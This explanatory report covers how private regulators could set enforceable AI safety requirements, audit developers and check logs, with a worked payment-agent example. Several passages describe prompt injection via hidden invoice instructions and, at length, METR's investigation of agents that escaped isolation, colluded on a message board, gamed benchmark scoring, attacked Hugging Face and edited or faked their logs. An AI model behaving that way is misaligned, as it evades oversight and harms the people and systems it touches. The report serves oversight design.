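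This leaves the indirect route that medicine uses when no trial has measured a test's effect on patients. According to *Extending an evidence hierarchy to include topics other than treatment*, assessors may, under certain conditions, link evidence that the test is accurate to evidence that its results change treatment, and then to the likely effect of that change on health. A licensing authority could likewise ask a private regulator to find deliberately planted versions of the dangerous fault while a skilled team tries to hide them, and to document releases that companies delayed or altered because of its findings. Experts would still have to judge whether those changes made a catastrophe less likely. The authority should have the regulator write down the reasoning behind that judgement in advance, including which near misses would count against it, so that later events can prove it wrong.

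## Turning a public safety goal into enforceable requirements

Nobody can enforce a goal such as "customers' money must be safe" until someone defines what counts as failing it. To turn the goal into rules, a private regulator states the outcome in measurable terms, lists the ways a system could miss it, and estimates how often each would happen and how much harm it would do. It then chooses an indicator and a threshold, writes the requirement, and sets the consequences of a breach in advance. Researchers published methods for several of these steps in 2025 and 2026. The evidence on penalties and certificates comes mostly from outside AI.

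### Stating the outcome

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent pays invoices for businesses and carries out 1 million tasks a month. It attempts an unauthorised payment in one task in 10,000, perhaps because a fraudster has hidden instructions in an invoice. That makes 100 attempts a month, and the government's goal is for at most one to succeed.

Even this goal could mean an average of one success a month or a strict limit of one in any month. If successes happen independently of each other, a company that averages exactly one a month will have two or more in about 26 per cent of months, so it would break the strict limit about three times a year. To keep such months down to 5 per cent, the average would have to fall to about 0.36 successes a month. The regulator has to choose between these readings before it writes anything else. It may also want a limit on money lost, since one stolen payment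 of $5 million is worse than fifty of $20.

The next step is to list the ways an unauthorised payment could happen. Engineers in other dangerous industries use two methods for this. Fault tree analysis starts from the bad result and works back to every combination of causes that could produce it. Event tree analysis starts from one event, such as a forged invoice arriving, and traces its possible consequences. For the payment agent, the list would include hidden instructions, misread amounts, stolen passwords and an employee who raises the spending limit without telling anyone.

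### Estimating the risk

A risk model estimates harm by breaking it into the events that have to happen first. Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, describe a detailed version for AI in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Their model multiplies how often a chain of events begins, the probability that it runs to the end, and the harm if it does. If 1 per cent of the payment agent's 100 monthly attempts succeed and the average loss per success is $5,000, the expected loss is $5,000 a month.

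Most of their examples concern cyberattacks, where the model is more elaborate. They split frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes, because AI could increase either. Combining every type of attacker, target and attack would give 560 scenarios, so they keep a small set chosen for plausibility, past incidents and how AI could help. They estimate the risk first without AI, using historical rates where these exist, and then with it. A regulator could reasonably hold an AI developer accountable for the difference.

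There is little historical data for most of these numbers, so experts estimate them. Each expert estimates alone, discusses the estimates with the others and then revises. An estimate consists of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies between them. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws random values from these ranges many times and combines them. This produces a distribution of possible losses, which a regulator can use to estimate the probability that damage will exceed a given sum in a year.

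Adding steps to a model does not always improve it. Narrow questions are easier to answer than broad ones, but two experts may have different attacks in mind when they answer them. Multiplying their answers can then produce a figure for an attack that could never happen.

Murray and colleagues tested one of their expert reviewers by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This is a good practice for any regulator to copy, but the test covered only one reviewer and three faults. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of false probabilities he would catch runs from about 29 to 100 per cent, and the result doesn't show whether the nine unaltered probabilities were right.

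### Choosing an indicator and a threshold

A key risk indicator is something a regulator can measure now that changes with the risk. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks because they are cheap to run and work on many models. They show experts about five tasks of increasing difficulty and ask, for each one, how likely a criminal group would be to succeed if that were the hardest task its AI model could reliably solve. The answers give a curve relating benchmark score to risk. A regulator could start with the level of risk the government will tolerate and use the curve to find the score at which extra safeguards become compulsory. Because the curve is based on expert opinion, a precise score does not mean the risk estimate is equally precise.

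AI developers' safety frameworks tend to set thresholds for what a model can do rather than for the resulting risk, and some lack even capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 22 per cent for its risk indicators. The developer had promised to measure its models' accuracy on biology benchmarks but had not said what level would be worrying, so there was no threshold for it to breach. By contrast, Murray and colleagues note that American aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

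For the payment agent, successful thefts are a poor indicator because they are rare and may be discovered only when a customer complains. The number of attempts is a better indicator. If attempts doubled to 200 a month, successful thefts would double too, even with the controls unchanged. The regulator could also plant unauthorised payments and count how many get past the controls.

A requirement built on these indicators might read: "Each month, the company runs planted payment attempts, of types the regulator chooses, through all its controls in their live settings. If more than the permitted number succeed, the company requires human approval for every payment within 24 hours, informs the regulator and submits a repair plan within ten days." This specifies the measurement, conditions, limit, action and deadline, so two inspectors should agree on whether the company has complied. Setting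 the permitted number is a statistical question that depends on how many attempts the company runs.

### When controls fail together

Suppose the company installs two controls. A filter searches incoming documents for hidden instructions, and a second AI model compares each payment with the customer's orders. Each stops 90 per cent of unauthorised attempts. If their failures are independent, 10 of the 100 attempts get past the filter and the second model stops 9 of those. One attempt succeeds, so the company meets the goal on average.

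Now suppose that 5 of the 100 attempts defeat both controls for the same reason, such as an instruction phrased in a way that neither detects. The controls still work independently on the other 95, and about one of those succeeds. In total, about 6 unauthorised payments succeed each month, six times the limit.

Testing the two controls separately would not show how many attempts defeat both. If each control stops exactly 90 of the 100 attempts, between zero and ten could defeat both, depending on how much their failures overlap. The regulator therefore has to send the same planted attempts through both controls and count those that defeat both.

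*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven techniques for making AI systems safe and tentatively concludes that many of them would fail under the same conditions. The analysis is theoretical, but it suggests that a control that fails more often can add more protection if it fails for different reasons. In the payment example, replacing the second model with an unrelated control that stops only 80 per cent of attempts would cut successes from about six to two or three. A spending limit in ordinary banking software might be such a control, because the wording of an invoice cannot change the limit.

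Experiments with AI systems show that shared failures are common. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write 48 versions of the same program and ran them on a million test inputs. On average, a single version failed 387 times and a majority vote of three versions failed 131 times. This is a useful improvement, but if the versions had failed independently, a vote of three would have failed less than once. Many of the shared failures came from parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous. A private regulator's vague requirement could cause the same problem, since every control built to satisfy it may contain the same misunderstanding.

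Controls bought from different suppliers can still fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same wrong answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, so using better models may not solve the problem.

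### Safety cases

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks.

The company writes the case and the regulator looks for flaws in it. For the payment agent, the main claim would be that no more than one unauthorised payment a month succeeds when the agent pays ordinary business invoices. Supporting claims would cover the number of attempts, the effectiveness of each control and how often the controls fail together. Each claim would need evidence and an argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI example for supporting a claim of no new cyberattack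 risk with evidence but no argument. A payment company would make the same mistake if it submitted two test reports, each showing that a control was 90 per cent effective, and left the regulator to assume that the controls failed independently.

Feakins and colleagues' larger complaint is that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and test flights only confirm this. An AI developer that argues only from a lack of dangerous behaviour in final tests has left out most of the case. Feakins and colleagues want it to cover training, release, later changes and retirement. They also warn of "paper safety", where the case only serves to approve a decision already made. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt similarly objects that writing safety cases harms developers' thinking, and says they should concentrate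 on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risk, collected throughout development, but a regulator will also receive cases that fall short of this standard.

AI also changes faster than the systems that engineers invented safety cases for. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that traditional safety cases rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, all of which modern AI lacks. The paper offers reusable templates in response. Templates help a regulator compare companies, but they may also make it easier for companies to produce convincing paperwork without making their systems safer.

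Small doubts about individual claims also add up. If a case depends on ten separate claims, a regulator that is 99 per cent sure of each can be only about 90 per cent sure that all ten are true, assuming errors in the claims are independent.

Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety cases into fixed rules, because safety cases are meant to let companies argue from their own circumstances. But a private regulator needs something definite to enforce, so it can make the argument's assumptions binding while leaving the argument itself flexible. If the payment company's case assumes that the agent and its monitor use unrelated models, switching both to the same model would breach the requirement, however well the new model performed. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that each audit conclusion list the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them no longer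 holds.

### Three methods for one goal

A government can set one goal and accept several kinds of requirements for meeting it. For example, Hadfield and Clark imagine seven regulators of facial recognition that all aim to ensure the technology works similarly for different demographic groups.

The three regulators that audit training data could require each group's share of the training images to match its share of the population, which they can check before anyone uses the system. But balanced data do not guarantee equal accuracy, because the cameras may still record some faces badly. The three regulators that test the system's results in operation could limit the difference in false match rates between groups. This limit is much closer to the goal, but checking it requires many samples from small groups and may reveal a problem only after it has harmed people. The seventh regulator's panel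 of citizens can consider circumstances that no ratio includes, but another panel may reach a different verdict on the same case.

The method also determines where a company can sell, because countries may license different regulators. In Hadfield and Clark's illustration, a company that chooses a data auditor can sell in Canada and Japan, one that chooses a panel can sell in Canada and the United Arab Emirates, and one that chooses a statistical tester can sell in all three. Each country can set its own demographic targets. A government sceptical of the panel's method could use data from a company the panel already regulates to check whether the method meets the government's targets.

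A licensing authority could compare methods more directly by giving all seven regulators the same set of systems, some with a planted bias, to see which methods find which faults. A data audit and a statistical test might well catch more together than either does alone, in which case insisting on a single method per company would be a mistake.

### What follows a breach

The mildest consequence is a corrective plan, in which the company agrees to fix a fault by a set date. A regulator can also attach conditions to a certificate, such as requiring a person to approve every payment above $1,000, or let the certificate expire unless the company passes another test. Certifiers in other fields use graduated sanctions. Under the Indian Pharmacopoeia Commission's *Certification Process*, which covers management systems and not AI, a certificate can be suspended until the company fixes the problem,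 narrowed if the company cannot support its full scope, or withdrawn if the company misses the deadline for corrective action.

Some consequences depend on other organisations. An insurer can charge a higher premium after a bad report, and a large customer can refuse to buy. Brundage and colleagues want governments to write audit requirements into their purchasing rules and to require the frontier companies they buy from to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. Either change would make a bad audit result more expensive for the company, even if the auditor had no power to fine it.

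Whether a penalty deters depends on its size and on the chance of detection. Suppose a company would gain $20 million by skipping a safety test and launching early, and the regulator has a 25 per cent chance of finding out. A penalty costs the company a quarter of its face value on average, so the calculation is:

**penalty needed > gain ÷ chance of detection = $20 million ÷ 0.25 = $80 million**

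If the penalty is below $80 million, the breach is profitable on average. The 25 per cent chance of detection could come from inspecting half of all launches and catching half of the breaches among them. If the regulator inspected every launch, that chance would double, and a penalty just above $40 million would be enough to make the breach unprofitable on average.

The same arithmetic applies to other sanctions. If losing a certificate would cost the company $30 million in sales, the threat deters only breaches worth less than $7.5 million at the same 25% rate of detection. Deterrence depends on the company's own estimate of the odds of being caught, so secret inspections deter less than ones it knows about.

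A private regulator may also be unable to collect a contractual fine of $80 million. A small company may not have the money, and American courts generally refuse to enforce a contract term that punishes a breach by setting damages far above any plausible loss. This legal limit is a strong reason for the government to authorize private regulators to collect fines, as it does in Hadfield and Clark's model. A regulator must also be willing to impose the fine, which is harder when the company can switch to another regulator.

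Very large fines also make false alarms more expensive, which strengthens the case for a second examination before any penalty.

### Certification schemes in 2026

Several organisations already certify or assess AI, although none is a licensed private regulator. The oldest of the schemes compared here relies on ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, a certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit every twelve months and then a full new audit. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) sets separate rules for the bodies that issue these certificates. The iTeh Standards catalogue shows that these rules cover special audits, suspension and withdrawal.

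AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents, published by the AI Underwriting Company. A certificate lasts twelve months and requires technical tests at least every three months to stay valid, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. Sensiba, an audit firm that sells this service, describes a review of the agent's code, settings and logs, followed by tests with thousands of hostile prompts. The British Standards Institution audits companies' operational controls for the scheme, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

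On 14 October 2026, BSI announced three assessments of its own. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes them.

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | What the company receives | Use to a regulator of the payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the organisation manages AI | A three-year certificate | Evidence of a process for handling risk |
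| AIUC-1 | The agent and the controls around it | A twelve-month certificate | Evidence of how the agent responds to attack |
| BSI biometric assessment | Documents, quality management and, where relevant, models and data | Preparation for EU certification, during a pilot | None, because it covers biometric systems |
| BSI language model assessment | The finished application's accuracy, consistency and toxicity | A report on its performance | Evidence about answers more than payments |
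| BSI risk management assessment | How the company controls one product's risks | A certificate, a technical report and a BSI mark | Evidence that someone has looked for the risks |

BSI's biometric scheme cannot yet provide the formal certification that some companies will need under the EU's AI Act, because BSI is still seeking the official status to issue it. The deadline for those companies is now 2 December 2027. The scheme for language models tests the finished product, including the customer's own data, instructions and safeguards. This is an advantage because the finished product can behave differently from the underlying model.

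None of these certificates would show that the payment agent lets through at most one unauthorised payment a month. AIUC-1 comes closest because it tests the agent repeatedly, but a regulator would still need to know whether those tests include unauthorised payments and measure the controls together. The regulator would also need a rule for changes to the agent between tests. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks and recommend a new review after each major release or serious incident.

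Standards bodies are working on more detailed rules. The German standards body DIN lists two drafts on which public comment closed in November 2026. One is a European standard for AI risk management (DIN, 2026), and the other is an international guide to designing AI assessment schemes (DIN, *ISO/IEC DIS 42007*, 2026).

### Checking the forecasts and the repairs

A regulator can check whether its risk estimates are calibrated by comparing forecasts with events. Events given a 20 per cent chance should happen about 20 per cent of the time. The regulator can also test the ranges that experts supply to a risk model. If the payment regulator's experts give fifty ranges, each with 80 per cent confidence, about forty should contain the true value. If only twenty-five do, the experts are overconfident and the regulator should widen their ranges before it sets a threshold. It should also score how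 narrow the ranges are, because a range from zero to a million attempts will always contain the true value but is too wide to help set a threshold.

Checking calibration requires many forecasts with known results, so the experts should predict things that happen often, such as the number of attempts next month or the share of planted payments that get through. Doing well on these forecasts does not prove that experts can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but the test can still identify those who are bad at estimating anything. Murray and colleagues add that a numerical forecast is easier to refute than a verbal one. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise occurs, its developers have a specific failed prediction to explain.

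As a second check, another team can estimate the risk independently. It receives the same facts about the system, builds its own risk model and sees the first team's figures only when it has finished. If the first team predicts one successful theft a month and the second predicts six, the regulator can compare the two models step by step. In the payment example, it would find that only the second team had allowed for shared failures.

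Murray and colleagues also explore using language models as estimators, because few people are expert in both AI and a given danger. This saves money, but a second language model is a poor substitute for a second team. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. If the forecasters are equally accurate, three model forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 contain about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, while three human forecasts with a correlation of 0.2 contain about as much as 2.1.

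The regulator should also test whether corrective orders work, ideally some months after the company reports that it has fixed the fault. The company may have fixed only the examples the regulator showed it, or a later update may have undone the fix. The regulator should therefore test with new examples of the same fault, once at the deadline and again after the next major update, and the tester should not know which systems were under an order. If eighteen of twenty fixes pass at the deadline but only eleven pass six months later, the orders are producing temporary fixes.

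The regulator should also re-test some systems that failed narrowly but received no order. Systems chosen because they scored badly will tend to score better next time by luck alone. Without this comparison group, the regulator would credit its orders with that improvement.

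## Obtaining and checking information from developers

Almost every check on the payment agent depends on information that only the company has. For example, a regulator cannot discover that the agent and its monitor now run on the same model unless somebody recorded the change. The regulator has to decide what the company must record, how much of it to inspect, how to read it, and how to notice what is missing. Financial regulators have done this for decades. For AI, the main example is METR's investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which METR carried out by agreement with OpenAI and without regulatory power.

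### What a company must record

Some existing laws rely on documents that companies write for the authorities. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese registry, created by a 2021 regulation, in which companies file the type of algorithm behind a recommendation system, details of how it works and their own assessment of its safety. California's SB 53 lets frontier developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify the claims, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report. A private regulator should require both documents like these and logs that software writes during the work, because the logs are harder for a company to polish before submitting them.

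| Record | Question it answers | Cost in secrecy or privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions, with their instructions, filters and tools | Is the system in use the one the regulator examined? | Filter settings can help attackers and competitors |
| Training and compute: each large run, its data sources and its chip-hours | Has the company trained a model it has not declared? | Exposes research methods and plans |
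| Internal deployments: who uses unreleased models, and with what permissions | What could an unreleased model damage? | Exposes future products and internal systems |
| Agent action logs: each instruction, command, result and time | What did the agent do, and which control stopped it? | Contains customers' messages, invoices and passwords |
| Evaluation results, including failed and abandoned tests | Did the company report only the good results? | Leaked test questions lose their value |
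| Safety decisions: who approved a release, on what evidence, and who objected | Did anyone with authority know about the problem? | Staff may stop writing candidly if they expect outsiders to read it |

A regulator can easily overlook models that a developer uses only internally. About 95 per cent of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A regulator that asked only about public products would not have known the model existed. Version records should also cover a model's settings, with a new version number whenever they change. Brundage and colleagues point out that the same model can become riskier when a company gives it a new tool, relaxes a filter or changes which requests it handles.

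The company should store an agent's logs where the agent cannot alter them. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack edited or deleted log files they could reach. This did not affect the transcripts METR read, because OpenAI recorded those separately. But some agents also took over the software that carried out their commands, so a transcript could show one command when another had run. METR found faked entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, all of them small tests. The best protection is a second record from whatever system the agent acts on. If the payment agent's log shows a refused payment and the bank's statement shows a completed one, the regulator knows something is wrong with the log.

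The company can use hashes to make later changes to a log detectable. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data, and changing even one character of the data produces a different code. The software adds each entry's hash to the next entry before hashing that one, which links the entries into a chain. Every night, the company sends the latest hash to the regulator. If anyone later edits an old entry, the recalculated chain will no longer match the hash that the regulator holds. The check can't detect an entry that was already false when the software wrote it.

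The regulator must also set how long the company keeps its records. Keeping customers' invoices for years creates a privacy risk, but early deletion can destroy evidence before anyone knows it matters. OpenAI's agents had been using improvised message boards in training since May, about two months before the attack, so a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the earliest evidence by the time of the attack. A regulator could require the company to keep full logs for a year, and after that only the fields the regulator needs for statistics. It should also require the company to stop deleting relevant records as soon as it discovers a serious incident.

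### Grades of access

An auditor with black-box access can send a model inputs and see its outputs, much as a customer can. The company can make this access more useful by providing several versions of the model and letting the auditor switch off the safety filters to see what could happen if they failed. Grey-box access adds some information about the model's internal workings and how the company trained and tested it. With white-box access, the auditor can examine the whole model, including its weights (the numbers set during training), and can retrain it to check for hidden abilities.

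To find out whether managers ignored a warning, the auditor needs governance records, such as release checklists and notes of who raised concerns, and interviews with staff. A checklist may show that the safety team approved a release on Monday, while an engineer remembers that the model went live the previous Friday.

Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit can give. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

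| Level | Length and cost | Typical access | What it can miss | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box tests, selected documents, a few interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Achievable |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box tests, samples of logs, compute records, safety cases, interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Expected by mid-2026 |
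| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box tests, training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware | Not yet feasible; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus hardware checks and inspections at short notice by several teams | Wholly new methods of evasion | Not yet feasible; possibly late 2027 |

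The dates for the top two levels assume heavy investment in the technology. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

An AAL-2 audit assumes that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor, so it is much more likely to detect a careless breach than a well-hidden one. Breaches that are harder to detect need larger penalties. Until AAL-3 becomes feasible, a private regulator will therefore have to penalize deliberate concealment far more heavily than negligence, or find other ways to detect concealment. Brundage and colleagues suggest rewarding employees who report it.

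A company can also refuse access. Brundage and colleagues propose that, unless the company has a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about whatever it withholds, as financial auditors do. In the European Union, a third of the members of an official panel of AI experts can ask the European Commission to demand documents from a developer, The Next Web reports.

### Sampling and anomaly detection

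Financial regulation offers a model for handling large volumes of records. Hadfield and Clark imagine a private regulator that requires banks to allow regular automated sampling of their transactions and of their AI systems' performance. They do not describe the procedure, but it could work as follows. The bank numbers every transaction and sends the regulator a hash of the complete list, so that it cannot change the list later. The regulator's software picks numbers at random, and the bank hands over the full records for those transactions. The software then repeats the bank's checks and compares the results with what the bank reported. The regulator should choose the sample itself, and only after the bank has committed to the list.

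Random sampling is a poor way to find rare events. The payment agent attempts one unauthorised payment in 10,000 tasks, so by the earlier formula the regulator would have to examine about 30,000 tasks for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. It can improve its chances by sampling large payments and new recipients more heavily, but it must correct for the uneven sampling when it estimates the overall rate.

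Anomaly detection software learns from past records what normal activity looks like and scores each new record by how far it departs from that. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of unauthorised attempts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of legitimate tasks. In a month with 1 million tasks and 100 unauthorised attempts, it will flag 90 real cases and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred will be right. Staff could limit their investigations to the few hundred highest scores, but they would then miss attempts that look fairly ordinary.

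An anomaly detector can also fail when misconduct becomes common. When the attack in the Hugging Face case began, 533 agents were already established on the message board, and over 90 per cent of them soon joined the attack. A detector that learned from those agents' behaviour that day would have classified the attack as normal. A regulator should therefore combine anomaly detection with fixed rules, such as a ban on contacting outside systems, and with some random sampling.

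### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to break into software through a specified weakness. Its developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents communicated this way, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked.

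On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the models involved, their instructions and reasoning, the order of events, concealment, collaboration and the benchmark's role. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were adequate. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

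The investigators worked from a copy of the message board, which contained over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 agent transcripts, most of them very long, which included the agents' written reasoning. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. Before the investigation, METR had argued that outside investigators should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Without that access, investigators can describe what agents did but will struggle to explain why.

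METR's most useful idea for a regulator was a test of whether OpenAI had handed over everything relevant. By the second visit, METR had about 285 transcripts selected by OpenAI. It drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace them to the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR could at first trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated coverage at roughly 30 per cent. It then supplied 1,196 transcripts, found by a simple search for the board's address, some of which METR already had. This time METR traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had posted them, and another six to a particular agent or its script.

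METR concludes that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for 99 out of 100 starts at about 94.6 per cent, but this set of transcripts is clearly more complete than the first. The fuller set also changed the findings, because METR had not discovered from the first set that agents had successfully faked some of their commands. A regulator should set the search rule itself and test for completeness before it starts the analysis, even though there is no sign that OpenAI chose the first set to mislead.

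### Using AI to read the logs

Nobody could have read the transcripts in six days, so METR used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. METR split the transcripts into sections and ran 12 searches over all of them, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with records. For every section, the model listed relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another AI agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others, then wrote a summary. The investigators checked what they could by hand but had to trust much of the rest. The $400,000 is within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for the cost of an entire AAL-1 audit.

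The AI readers made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and the AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reader to review the case, it suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the action.

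GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5 per cent of the attacking agents. METR did not notice the model lying in its analysis but could not rule this out, and worried that reading so much about agents helping one another might encourage it to do the same. Ryan Greenblatt, the contractor from Redwood, called the work a "slop-vestigation", The Next Web reports. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge said that the field was using "unproven and currently flawed tools to supplement completely inadequate human time". METR accepts much of this criticism but points out that it could not have investigated without AI in the time available.

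These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. METR's account of what agents posted on the board is fairly reliable, because anyone with the data can check the quotations against the original posts. Its finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is much weaker, because it relies on an AI reader to detect deception, and METR had already seen that reader understate it. A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect record of its behaviour.

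A regulator could reduce the risk of collusion by using a model from a different developer, although models from different companies can also share errors. It would also need control over its own tools, because a company under a hostile investigation might not be as helpful as OpenAI was to METR. METR's work went faster after OpenAI raised its limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (pieces of words) a minute, and METR could not do the work properly until OpenAI switched off filters that had wrongly flagged the analysis as hacking.

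### Analysing secret data without taking it away

On-site review is the simplest way to protect secrets. The company sets up a room with computers that hold the records but cannot send them elsewhere. The auditors work there under a confidentiality agreement, and the company checks their notes for secrets before the notes leave the building. Companies considering a merger use similar "clean rooms" to examine each other's books.

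The final check is the weak point, because it lets a company remove embarrassing facts along with secret ones. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR dealt with this by stating at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. A private regulator should insist on the right to make such a statement, and on sending the unredacted report to the licensing authority.

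A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip whose contents even the computer's owner cannot normally read. A regulator could use one to test a developer's secret model without seeing the model or revealing its secret test questions to the developer. The two sides first agree on a program that will run the test and release only the score. The chip then produces an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running, and both sides check it. The developer sends in its encrypted model, and the regulator sends in its encrypted questions. The enclave decrypts them, runs the test, releases the score and erases the rest.

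Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested a system of this kind, built by the non-profit OpenMined, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. An enclave can prove which program ran, but the regulator still has to check in other ways that the developer supplied the same model that it sells to customers, or a complete set of logs.

Differential privacy protects individuals when a company releases statistics about them. The company adds random noise to each answer, so that the result would be almost equally likely whether or not any one person was in the data. Formally, let D and D′ be two sets of data that differ by one person, M the method of answering, and S any set of possible answers. The method is differentially private if:

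**P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)**

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller value means more privacy. If ε is 0.5, including one person's data can make any answer at most 1.65 times as likely.

For example, suppose the regulator asks how many of the payment company's customers had an unauthorised payment attempt last month. One person can change this count by at most one, so the company draws a random number from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak, with a scale of 1/ε, or 2. It adds this number to the true count and sends the regulator the result. If the true count is 100, the result will fall between 94 and 106 about 95 per cent of the time. Each further question weakens the protection, because the values of ε add together. After ten such questions, ε totals 5 and the limit on the ratio has risen from 1.65 to about 148.

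Noise of this size hardly matters when the count is 100, but it would make the method useless for checking that at most one theft succeeds each month, because a true count of one could easily come out as five. Differential privacy suits statistics about large groups, such as error rates among different kinds of customer, but a regulator looking for a single serious event needs the actual record. Differential privacy also does not protect the company's own trade secrets. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a bank's regulator could either prescribe a technique or let banks propose their own, provided these pass the regulator's tests.

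### Checking the records and the readers

A regulator can check a developer's records against records kept by someone else. Suppose a cloud supplier bills a developer for 20 million chip-hours in a quarter. The developer's logs show 9 million for training, 8 million for serving customers and 2 million for internal use, which leaves 1 million unexplained. If the developer's last major model took 4 million chip-hours to train, the gap could be an undisclosed training run a quarter of that size. It could also be crashed jobs and idle machines, so the regulator should ask the developer to explain the gap before alleging wrongdoing.

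The totals can match even when the developer has disguised a training run as customer service. To detect this, the regulator can estimate how many chip-hours the recorded customer requests should have needed. The bills must also come directly from the supplier. A developer with its own data centre has no such bills, so the regulator would have to use electricity readings, which are less precise. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of compute accounting technically difficult and expect auditors at the lower assurance levels to take the company's figures largely on trust.

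The regulator can test whether a company's logs are complete by planting events. With permission from senior management, it has agents perform 60 harmless but distinctive actions at times the logging staff do not know, then requests the logs in the ordinary way. If all 60 actions appear, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that the logs miss fewer than 5 per cent of actions of that type. The regulator can test its compute accounting similarly, by arranging an undeclared training job of known size and checking whether its own analysts notice.

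The planted events should include difficult cases. METR had to estimate when most of the agents' actions took place, because its transcripts gave times only for the start and end. It tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from the others. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Most of the known times were easy to estimate because they tended to cluster together. METR recognised this problem and also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions.

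Checking an AI reader's work against a person's is slow, because a transcript of 1 million tokens contains roughly 750,000 words and would take someone about 50 hours to read. It is more practical to have people check short passages chosen at random, including some that the AI did not flag. One of METR's searches, for agents that had considered warning a human, returned ten results, of which only three to six were genuine. METR's search for faked commands also missed some, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

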